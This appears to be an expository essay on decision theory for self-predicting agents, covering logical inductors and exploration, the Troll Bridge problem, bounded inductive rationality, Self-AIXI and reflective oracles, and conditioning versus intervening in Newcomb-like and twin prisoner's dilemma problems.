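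Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It spends this money on conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false. Its bets keep the expected utility of taking the $5 at about 0.5 and that of taking the $10 at about 0, and no other trader can afford to move either figure much. So the agent takes the $5. The bet on the $5 was accurate and the bet on the $10 is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

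A trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares, for example by selling one share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets 1" and buying a hundredth of a share in "the agent takes the $10". If the agent took the $10, the trader would owe $1 and receive one cent, a loss of 99 cents. If the agent takes the $5, both holdings are worthless and the trader owes nothing. The rule against exploitation corrects false beliefs only through bets that lose money, so it can't correct a belief if the bets on it are never settled.

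One reader proposed giving other traders enough money before each decision to keep the probability of every action above ε. Sam Eisenstat answered that the wealthy trader would still lose nothing. Its bet is settled only if the agent takes the $10, whatever probability the market assigns to that.

The argument has a gap, because anyone who reads the agent's world program can prove that taking the $10 yields 1. The forum essay *passing troll bridge* points out that in the standard construction, a trader can bet without limit on a sentence that already has a proof, because it can't lose. If the proof appears in time, a small trader can therefore outbid the wealthy one, and the agent takes the $10. The essay concludes that the argument for an inductor that settles on the $5 is invalid as it stands, but suggests that choosing the order in which proofs appear could probably still produce such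 an inductor. Eisenstat also thinks that an inductor would get this case right if it gave proven sentences probability 1 and respected simple logical relations between sentences. But he treats the two bills as an illustration. The method is meant for decisions where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, so there is no proof that would let a small trader outbid the wealthy one.

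### What exploration costs

Exploration fixes the agent with the two bills, as it fixed the algorithm that always went right. If the market becomes more than 1 − ε confident that the agent will take the $5, the agent takes the $10 and the wealthy trader loses its bet. *Troll Bridge* describes a progression from the chicken rule to exploration. An agent can take an action when it proves that it won't, when it assigns the action probability 0, when it assigns the action a probability below ε, or at random with probability ε. All four rules give the agent a consistent way to suppose that it takes the action, and the last two also give it experience of the consequences.

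Exploration can lead an agent to take disastrous actions. With ε at 0.01, an agent that makes a million decisions will take an action it thinks is a mistake about ten thousand times. *Musings on Exploration* gives launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as examples of disastrous actions. If an environment contains an inescapable trap, an agent that explores forever is guaranteed to fall in. *Musings on Exploration* favors an agent that explores only when it expects the information to be worth the loss, and that defers to a human when it suspects a trap. It also predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would remove its exploration step. A commenter disagreed, arguing that an agent that understood what exploration was for might keep it.

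Another commenter defended exploration by arguing that the agent can learn mostly from simpler agents. An agent with an enormous brain can simulate one with a slightly smaller brain facing the two bills, and see what happens when the smaller agent takes the $10. Each agent then runs only a small risk of exploring disastrously. The essay's author replied that in the usual version the agent still explores forever, no matter how much it has learned from others.

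Letting ε shrink over time, a natural compromise, creates loopholes. Suppose ε is 1/n on day n, and left is the better option. A wealthy trader bets that going left would be worth nothing, but only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On those days, a second trader keeps the price of "the agent goes left" just above 1/n, so the agent never explores. If this takes one share each time, the second trader spends about 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5, and its total loss never goes much above $1. A third trader keeps the estimated value of going right slightly above zero, also at limited cost. The agent therefore never goes left on those days, and the first trader never has to pay. If ε had stayed at 0.01, the second trader would have lost about a cent on each of those days until its money ran out.

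The same trick works for any rate of decline that is quick to compute, because a trader can pick days that are sparse enough. Exploration can still become rarer over time, but the agent must explore infinitely often within every set of days that is quick to compute.

The third cost is subtler. An action that an agent takes in order to explore can differ from the same action taken because it looks best. It may need less calculation, for instance, or be harder for others to predict. Garrabrant shows the effect by changing the utility of the two bills to

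U = (A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000

where A is the amount taken and P is the inductor's own probability. The agent gains a little by taking the $10 and much more if the inductor expects it to take the $5. With ε at 0.01 the figures are:

| | Takes the $5 | Takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inductor 99% sure of the $5 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Inductor 99% sure of the $10 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that nearly always took the $5 would get a utility of about 0.104. But whenever it explored, it would find that taking the $10 gave 0.005 more, because the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore and so assigns the same probability whether or not it does. The agent therefore learns to take the $10, the inductor learns to predict this, and the agent's utility falls to about 0.011.

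This is close to Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows no more than the agent does, and a defender of taking both boxes would say that the agent has learned the truth. Garrabrant considers it a failure because the agent misses the larger reward. Either way, exploration has changed the kind of decision the agent makes, because it works like a randomised experiment, which breaks the link between an action and its usual causes. An agent built to condition on its actions therefore learns roughly the values it would have found by intervening. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If the opponent tries to imitate the agent, both could cooperate. But the opponent doesn't expect the agent's occasional random betrayals, so they pay off. The agent then learns to betray, and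 the opponent learns to expect it.

If the agent fixes in advance, based on rough early beliefs, when it will explore, a predictor can foresee the exploration, but so can the agent. By the time it decides, the agent again knows that it won't take certain actions, so it can't condition on taking them.

An agent can follow a bad policy even when the predictor is perfect. In Garrabrant's second example, the agent sees a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If the bit is 1, it gets a large reward provided that a very powerful predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on a 0, which is worth 0.005, and the $10 on a 1, which is worth 0.110 with the reward. This averages 0.0575, while always taking the $10 is worth 0.010. But an agent that has seen a 0 has nothing to gain from the prediction, and one that has seen a 1 can no longer affect what it would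 have done on a 0, so the agent takes the $10 both times. Garrabrant compares the problem to poker, where playing a weak hand in a certain way helps to disguise strong ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent could choose its whole policy using the probabilities it had before seeing the bit. Nobody knows how to make a logical inductor do this, because its beliefs don't come from updating a fixed set of starting probabilities.

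### A troll that reacts to exploration

*Troll Bridge* also gives its problem to an agent that uses probabilities and so, unlike the proof-based agent, can weigh a small risk. This agent crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, stays if it gives staying probability 0, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected utility, staying if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first clause. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It can reason as follows:

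1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross.
3. I didn't cross because it looked better, since I was sure it would yield −10 and staying yields 0. So I crossed because I gave crossing probability 0.
4. Then the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent stays where it is. The same argument would work if the penalty for the explosion were 0.000001 instead of 10, because the agent is certain of the explosion and never weighs that penalty against the 10 it could gain. In this case, both the refusal and the reason for it are mistaken.

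The essay considers whether experience would correct this, using an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and sometimes crosses at random. The troll now also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, since that is a poor reason to cross. The essay claims, without giving a proof for this case, that an agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, but will eventually find the argument from Löb's theorem and never deliberately cross again.

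An agent that learns by trial and error, without logic, can also fail here. If it crosses only when exploring, every crossing ends in an explosion. But if it starts out optimistic, it crosses deliberately, finds the bridge safe and keeps crossing. *Musings on Exploration* argues from cases like this that the troll is an unfair test. For almost any learning method, one can design a troll that punishes how that method explores. Even a person would do badly if the bridge exploded whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual". This is a good defence of the trial-and-error learner, which reacts sensibly to what it sees, but not of the logical agent, which stops crossing after a long run of successes.

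*passing troll bridge* offers a partial solution. In its version, crossing safely is worth 1, staying 0.5 and an explosion 0. In an ordinary logical inductor, a proof that crossing fails affects the agent's behaviour because it would let some trader place an enormous bet on failure. The essay limits how many shares a trader can move at once. It then adds a wealthy trader that buys shares in a safe crossing whenever their price falls below 51 cents. This trader profits each time the agent crosses deliberately, so it should stay rich enough to keep the agent crossing. It influences the agent in the same way as the trader that held the agent to the $5, but the belief it supports is true.

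The result depends on an unproved assumption about gambling, and it requires that news of explosions arrive no faster than news of safe crossings. Someone must also know in advance which belief the wealthy trader should support. The modified market is no longer strictly a logical inductor, although the author reports that it keeps all the properties proved in *Logical Induction*. The author calls the solution "horribly hacky" and expects a proper one not to need exploration steps.

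### Judging only by rewards received

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates that option's reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory defines no reward for the options the agent didn't pick, so it avoids the question of what they would have yielded.

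The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those it can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. On those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

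The agent may ignore a hypothesis that promises an attractive reward only if it has tried the hypothesis and found that it doesn't deliver. An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid out per round shrinks towards zero.

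Suppose the $5 bill is worth 0.5 and the $10 bill is worth 1. One hypothesis recommends the $5, promises 0.5, and has been winning every round. Another recommends the $10 and promises 1, but has no money. It saves its allowance until it can bid 0.51. It then wins, pays 0.51 and receives 1, and from then on it can bid 1 every time. A hypothesis can't keep the agent from the $10 by claiming that the $10 is worthless. It can only do so by promising a higher reward, and it loses money if the agent doesn't get that reward.

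The theory also handles a problem that makes ordinary decision theory contradict itself. One option pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it was going to pick, and would then prefer the other. A bounded agent learns only from the payoffs it receives, so it ignores the fact that the second option would have paid 1 when it took the first. It gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, while the hypothesis that recommends the first and predicts a payoff of ½ is always right, so the agent learns to take the first option almost every time.

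Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that if one option always guarantees some reward, and the agent can easily identify the option and the guarantee, the agent receives at least that much on average. It also learns to value a bet on distant binary digits of π at ½ if it can't predict them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) observes that decision problems of this kind depend only on logical questions that a finite calculation can settle, because the agent has to receive its reward at some point. In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box. Two such agents playing the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, but the theory doesn't imply that they will, since it allows almost any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself.

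They considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor, but rejected this because of the trouble with untaken actions. Randomising would help, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. They also reject the common aim of minimising regret, the difference between what an agent got and what the best option would have given it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the other option would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second option gets 0.25 and has no regret.

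The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would have to test this hypothesis but never could, because the hypothesis would always recommend an action that the agent wasn't taking. Like the box with two lights, it would defeat any agent whose choice it could predict in time. So the agent stays unpredictable to the hypotheses it considers, without a rule that makes it act against their predictions.

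The theory doesn't remove the danger of exploring. The auction has no separate exploration step for a troll to detect, since every choice tests whichever hypothesis won. But the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, including one that recommends flying into the ground and predicts a reward of 1. These tests lose little reward on average, because the allowances that fund them shrink. The low average loss is reassuring only if a bad choice loses just one round's reward and the next decision comes as usual. The theory is about choosing well in the present round and doesn't account for how a choice affects later ones.

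## Universal agents that learn a separate model of their own policy

Unlike the auction among hypotheses, AIXI takes all later rounds into account when it chooses. It assumes that each of its later actions will be the best one available, so it needs no other beliefs about them. A variant, Self-AIXI, instead learns to predict what it will do. No real computer could run either agent exactly, but they are useful for studying whether an agent that relies on predicting itself can, in principle, do as well as one that plans perfectly.

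### From AIXI to Self-AIXI

AIXI's beliefs about the world form a mixture, written ξ. Every computable environment starts with some weight, and environments that a short program can describe start with more. After each observation, environments that predicted it well gain weight and the others lose it. The mixture's own prediction, ξ(e | h, a), is the weighted average of all their predictions. Each observation e includes a reward r between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of an action is:

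Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + γ × V(h, a, e)]

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of the position the agent is in afterwards. AIXI sets this value by assuming that it will then choose the best action:

AIXI: V(h) = the highest Q(h, a) of any action a

The same assumption applies at every later step, so AIXI has to search through all possible sequences of actions and observations, and repeat the search after each new observation.

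Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), replace this search with a prediction. Self-AIXI has a second mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be running. When it acts, the policies that gave that action a high probability gain weight. It values a position by averaging over what it expects to do there:

Self-AIXI: V(h) = Σ ζ(a | h) × Q(h, a)

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest Q. It therefore optimises only its present action and uses its self-model to predict its later ones. The two mixtures are separate, so observations change only ξ and actions change only ζ. Unlike an agent with one joint model of actions and observations, Self-AIXI never treats its own action as evidence about which environment it is in.

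### A two-step example

In the earlier example, an agent can take $6 now, or pay $2 to open a case and then choose between a $10 bill and a $5 bill. AIXI assumes it will take the $10 bill, so it values the case at 10 − 2 = $8 and opens it. If Self-AIXI gives probability p to taking the $10 bill, it values the case at 10p + 5(1 − p) − 2 = 3 + 5p dollars, so it opens the case only if p is above 0.6.

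Suppose ζ contains just two policies, which differ only in which bill they take. One takes the larger bill and has weight 0.1, and the other picks a bill at random and has weight 0.9. Then p is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, the case is worth $5.75, and the agent takes the $6.

Now suppose the agent sometimes finds the two bills in front of it without having to open a case. No later choice depends on this one, so its self-model doesn't matter and it simply takes the ten. Each time it does so, its self-model changes:

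| Times it has taken the ten | Weight of "takes the larger bill" | p | Value of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | $5.75 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | $5.95 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | $6.27 |

After the second time, the agent opens the case. It still plans only one step ahead, but now makes the choice AIXI would make by searching two steps ahead.

The improvement can also spread to earlier choices. Suppose the case is in a locked room, and the agent can either buy the key for $1 or take $6.50 and leave. Buying the key is better, since it can lead to 8 − 1 = $7. But if the agent expects to take the $6 once it is inside, the key is worth only $5. Once it is sure that it would take the ten, the key is worth 5 + 2q, where q is its probability of opening the case. It therefore buys the key once it has seen itself open enough cases to raise q above 0.75. Meulemans and colleagues describe this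 as the planning horizon getting longer. Once the self-model predicts the results of one-step planning, planning one more step amounts to planning two steps, and so on.

MuZero, a program that learned to play go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, improves in a similar way. It searches ahead and trains a neural network to predict the actions the search recommends. The network then guides later searches, which produce better actions for it to learn from. Catt and colleagues wanted to give this successful method a theoretical basis. They also compared computable approximations of the two ideal agents in five environments. Self-AIXI's approximation did better than AIXI's in three and equally well in the other two.

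The example assumed that opening the case told the agent nothing about its policy. Suppose instead that the agent has taken the ten once, and that the policy that takes the larger bill would now open the case with probability 0.9 and the random policy with probability 0.5. If the agent conditions on opening the case, the weight of the first policy rises from 0.18 to 0.29 and the case is worth $6.21, so the agent opens it. If the agent doesn't update the weights, the case is worth $5.95 and it takes the $6. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, notes that one equation in the original paper doesn't update the weights, which would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist. The equation is probably a mistake, because the rest of the original paper has the agent condition on its action.

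### What the convergence theorem assumes

Catt and colleagues' main theorem compares the value of following AIXI's policy from the current history with the value of following Self-AIXI's. It measures both values by ξ, and averages the difference over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment. This average shrinks to zero as time passes, provided that:

- the true environment has positive weight in ξ;
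- Self-AIXI's own policy has positive weight in ζ;
- Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which limits how badly it would do after actions it doesn't take.

The theorem also assumes finitely many possible actions and observations. Its result concerns the rewards that ξ predicts. To extend it to the rewards the true environment gives, Catt and colleagues also assume that, on the histories Self-AIXI produces, ξ becomes accurate about what would happen if the agent switched to AIXI's policy.

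The off-policy condition is the hardest to interpret. Let Δ be the agent's shortfall at some point, meaning the value it would lose by carrying on as it does instead of acting optimally from then on. From some time onward, the following must hold on average:

largest expected Δ after any action ≤ (1 + α) × expected Δ after the agent's own action

where 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. If γ is 0.9, the largest shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent above the usual one. If γ is 0.99, the margin is about 1 per cent, so the condition is stricter for more patient agents.

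The proof needs this condition because the self-model becomes accurate only about situations the agent gets into. In those situations, each action comes within a small amount β of the best single step, and β shrinks to zero. Without the condition, the optimal action could lead somewhere else, where the agent would do much worse. If δ is the largest average shortfall from some time on, the condition gives δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, so δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)). As β shrinks to zero, so does δ.

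The agent with the case can violate the condition if it never comes across the two bills outside the case. Suppose it cares only about the present round. After it takes the $6, it has no choices left, so its shortfall is zero. If it opened the case, it would expect to get $7.75 from the bills when it could get $10, a shortfall of $2.25, which is larger than any multiple of zero. The agent keeps taking the $6, so it never tests its belief about which bill it would take, as with the false belief about the $10 bill. So p stays at 0.55, even though the agent would in fact take the ten.

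Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the standard way of weighting hypotheses by simplicity, which depends on the programming language used to measure program length. They proved that for some choice of language and some computable environment, Self-AIXI never comes to act as well as its own beliefs about the environment would allow, even though both the true environment and the agent's own policy have positive weight. Planning a larger fixed number of steps ahead doesn't help. The proof builds on earlier work on dogmatic beliefs, which keep an agent from ever trying the actions that would refute them.

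One remedy is to let the number of planning steps grow without limit. Meulemans and colleagues show that their own agents then do not need the off-policy condition, but the added steps bring back much of the planning that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) keeps the one-step planning and adds exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability τ. If τ is 0.1 and there are two actions, each has a probability of at least 0.05, and any particular sequence of three has a probability of at least 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. The agent's errors about a three-step detour can then be at most roughly 8,000 times its errors about its usual path. Because that factor is fixed and the errors about the usual path shrink to zero, the errors about the detour do too. Discounting makes events after a long enough detour unimportant.

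Kim and Lee conclude that the agent eventually comes within some margin ε of the best possible value in the true environment. The margin can't shrink to zero, because the agent never stops exploring. In the example, it will sometimes open the case by chance and see itself take the ten. With τ at 0.1, it still has a 5 per cent chance of taking the five, so opening the case is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 − 2 = $7.75 instead of $8. That is still enough for it to open the case whenever it isn't exploring.

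This guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the environment contains traps, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from the current history onward. An agent that has explored its way into an inescapable trap counts as optimal if no policy could now do better. Catt and colleagues chose a different standard, citing a result that agents that become optimal in this sense in every environment are certain to die.

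### An agent outside its own hypothesis class

Exploration removes the off-policy condition, but the agent's own policy must still have positive weight in ζ. This is an instance of the grain-of-truth condition, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied in repeated games in 1993. If the true policy starts with a weight of 0.001, the mixture gives every sequence of actions at least a thousandth of the probability that the true policy gives it. If the mixture kept making bad predictions, its probability for the actual sequence would eventually fall below this bound, so its predictions must converge to the true policy's action probabilities. This convergence isn't guaranteed if the true policy has no weight.

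Self-AIXI would naturally consider the class of all computable policies. But to choose an action, it has to average over all of them, and no program can compute that average exactly. Its own policy is therefore more complex than any policy in the class, so it has no weight in the average.

Adding the policy to the class doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the agent's initial beliefs, which can also change its policy. The same approach works for the environment mixture ξ, because averaging ξ with itself gives ξ. Self-AIXI's policy is different because the agent tries to improve on ζ rather than imitate it. Even an agent without an explicit self-model can have this problem. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI, for example, predicts directly how much reward will follow each action. Since that reward depends on what AIQI does later, its hypotheses must include the correct effects of its own policy.

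Some small classes do contain their own best responses. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consider the strategies that cooperate until a set round and then always betray, switching early if either player betrays first. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, one strategy in the class is a best response. But this class works only for a single known game. According to Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, nobody found a rich class with this property until 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's work.

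### How a reflective oracle closes the loop

The solution uses a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs A greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

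Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program's probability of outputting A is greater than ½, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. Always answering yes would make the probability of A 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so both answers would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the probability of A is exactly ½, in which case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. If the program asks about 0.7 instead of ½, the oracle must answer yes 30 per cent of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

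An agent can use the oracle to predict a program's output without running the program. It asks whether the probability of an output is above ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the answer, and keeps halving the remaining range. Two agents can predict each other this way without simulating each other forever. For programs that may never finish, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs. Every program then defines a proper policy, and a mixture over all these policies is itself one of them.

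The agent's choice must belong to the class as well. It can estimate the value of two actions as precisely as it likes, but no finite number of estimates can establish that the values are exactly equal. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor get around this by scaling values to lie between 0 and 1 and constructing a program that outputs A with probability:

½ × [V(A) − V(B) + 1]

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than ½. If opening the case is worth 0.627 and taking the $6 is worth 0.6, the probability is about 0.513, so the oracle answers yes and the agent opens the case. If the two actions are worth the same, the probability is ½ and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. The procedure uses only ordinary computation and the oracle, so the agent's policy is in the class it has beliefs about.

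Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a class. One of them assumes that for every randomising policy, the class includes a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the randomising policy gives more than some fixed minimum probability. The oracle's class violates this assumption because it includes a policy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on a list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on that list, so each one takes, at some step, an action that the contrary policy would never take.

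### What the oracle proves about self-prediction

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor prove two theorems about Self-AIXI. The first covers environment mixtures whose predictions an ordinary program can estimate to any chosen precision. But no program can list all such environments, so the theorem doesn't provide a mixture over all of them. The second theorem avoids this limitation by letting environments consult the oracle too. In both cases, ζ gives positive weight to every policy in the oracle's class, which includes a version of Self-AIXI that breaks ties at random. If the true environment also has positive weight in ξ, the agent's predictions of its own behaviour become accurate on the histories it goes through.

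These theorems don't show that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor don't address the off-policy condition, which they call "slightly unnatural", and they note that nobody had shown it to hold for any pair of policy and environment classes. Kim and Lee's proof for the version that explores doesn't use this condition, but it does require a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can supply.

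In games, players with access to the oracle also end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone, if they know the game, repeat it indefinitely and have beliefs about one another that cover the oracle's class. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Players who care almost entirely about the current round learn to choose each side about half of the time, even though their theory of choice doesn't require them to randomise.

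For players who don't know the game, the result uses Thompson sampling. A player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the hypothesis's current probability, acts optimally for it for a while, and then picks again. The probability that the player's strategy is close to a best response approaches 1.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are these strategies. This means that a program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is, so an agent that had to act by a deadline could not rely on it.

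The other difficulty is that the agents must share an oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, partly because they can treat programs that may never halt differently, and some aren't limit-computable. If two agents use different oracles, each agent's class of hypotheses may not include the other agent. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, although they speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is easier to accept for one agent predicting itself, since the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about its policy and its environment. The true environment doesn't have to use the oracle, as long as it is among the environments the agent considers.

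## When the agent's own actions count as evidence about the world

Self-AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence about its environment. But an agent that plays against a copy of itself learns something about its opponent when it decides what to do. An agent with a single set of beliefs about everything, including itself, can use such connections, but it can also make mistakes that Self-AIXI can't.

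### Looking into the box

For a single choice, an agent can either condition on its action or intervene on it. When more choices follow, Everitt and colleagues find two ways of conditioning and only one of intervening. Let h be the history so far, s the hidden facts, a the next action, and π the policy that the agent will follow for the rest of its life. The methods differ in the probability they give to the hidden facts:

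Conditioning on the next action: P(s | h, a)

Conditioning on the whole policy: P(s | h, π)

Intervening: P(s | h)

All three treat past actions as evidence because h includes them. They differ only in how they treat the agent's current and future actions.

One of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is as likely to be full as empty, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. The value of each plan in dollars is:

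| Plan | Next action | Whole policy | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The top row shows how the two ways of conditioning differ. An agent that conditions only on its next action, which is to look in the box, expects to find the million half of the time, because choosing to look is not evidence about what is inside. An agent that conditions on its whole policy also treats its plan to take one box whatever it sees as evidence. The predictor nearly always fills the box for agents with that plan, so this agent expects to find the million 99 per cent of the time.

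But it can't carry out the plan, because once it has seen the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, and it would take the extra $1,000 as well. Everitt and colleagues restrict agents to policies they will still want to follow later, so both conditioning agents leave the box closed and take only that box. The agent that conditions on its next action would even pay up to $489,000 not to look. The intervening agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes either way.

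The same requirement stops an agent that conditions on its policy from trying to make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. The agent would have no reason to carry out the plan once it rained, so the plan doesn't count as one of its options.

In another version, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The intervening agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, because it expects only $501,000 without the contract. It then takes one box and ends up with $700,000. The conditioning agents expect $990,000 without the contract, so they don't sign.

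### Three agents and a parasite

The three agents each choose a different plan in the case of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. In the version Everitt and colleagues calculate, half of all agents have the parasite. Untreated illness has a utility of −10, seeing the doctor −4 and petting a kitten 1. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten and pets it 20 per cent of the time. An infected one meets a kitten 20 per cent of the time and pets it in 80 per cent of those meetings.

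An agent that conditions on its next action values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it pays the doctor. An agent that conditions on its policy of leaving kittens alone values skipping at −3.5, so it doesn't pay. The intervening agent values skipping at −4.4 and pays, but unlike the other two, it would pet any kitten it met.

The figure of −3.5 depends on an arbitrary detail of the model. An infected agent that meets no kitten still makes a second choice, which has no effect, and the model gives each option an even chance. Half of these histories therefore don't match the agent's policy, which makes illness look rarer. Without this second choice, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the agent that conditions on its policy would see the doctor too. Agents that never meet a kitten are all ill in this model, yet they can't break a policy of leaving kittens alone. The example shows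 that the two ways of conditioning can give different results, but it only weakly supports the idea that an agent can reassure itself by adopting a policy.

### One forecast for actions and observations

AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as inputs. Wyeth and Hutter define a variant, joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate the whole stream of actions and observations. The agent plans to maximize expected reward, predicting each observation from the history and the action. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its observations, so joint AIXI treats its next action as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

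Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can go wrong in a simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI learns this rule whatever actions it takes. But for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's forecast never becomes reliable, because it infinitely often assigns the correct reward a probability below a fixed number less than 1.

No program can compute such a sequence, but joint AIXI might still choose one, because no program can compute its choices either. Its actions come from outside its own class of hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter treat them as if an adversary had picked them. They point out that joint AIXI might never choose one of the bad sequences, so nobody knows whether it would fail when choosing its own actions.

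Joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses are programs that stop producing output. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 is also a partial fix, because the agent then learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. The problem comes from hypotheses that leave out the agent, and a reflective oracle can fix this. So Wyeth and Hutter's results don't show that a single forecast of actions and observations is a mistake.

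### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues build their theory on the same kind of joint forecast. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe λ gives a probability for every action of the agent and for every observation, after every history. When the agent acts, it updates its beliefs:

new weight of λ = old weight of λ × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here ρ(a | h) is the self-model's probability for the action, averaged over all the universes. The agent then updates on the observation that follows in the same way. Every action needs a positive probability because the update divides by ρ(a | h).

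Meulemans and colleagues prove that this extra update does not affect behavior when an agent's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. The agent then behaves just like one that keeps the two apart. The theory gives new results only when the beliefs are coupled, meaning that the agent expects some policies to go together with some environments more often than they would by chance.

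They expect coupling because agents may have a common origin, like AI systems built from the same base model or animals that share genes, and because agents may arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses will also have coupled beliefs, because describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones.

Coupled beliefs can also improve predictions, and on average over the universes the agent considers, they predict at least as well as the same beliefs without the coupling. But this average uses the agent's own weights on those universes, so coupling may still worsen the predictions of an agent that is wrong about how similar others are to it.

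### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. One player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent is 80 per cent confident that the other player is a copy and otherwise expects an unrelated player. To add some simple figures, suppose that it thinks any player, itself included, is as likely to cooperate as to defect. Its beliefs are then:

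| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| I defect | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent conditions on cooperating, the other player cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it conditions on defecting, that probability is 0.1, so defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, and the agent cooperates. If it intervenes instead, the other player cooperates with probability 0.5 either way, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, and the agent defects. With these payoffs, a conditioning agent cooperates whenever the other player's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher given that the agent cooperates than given that it defects.

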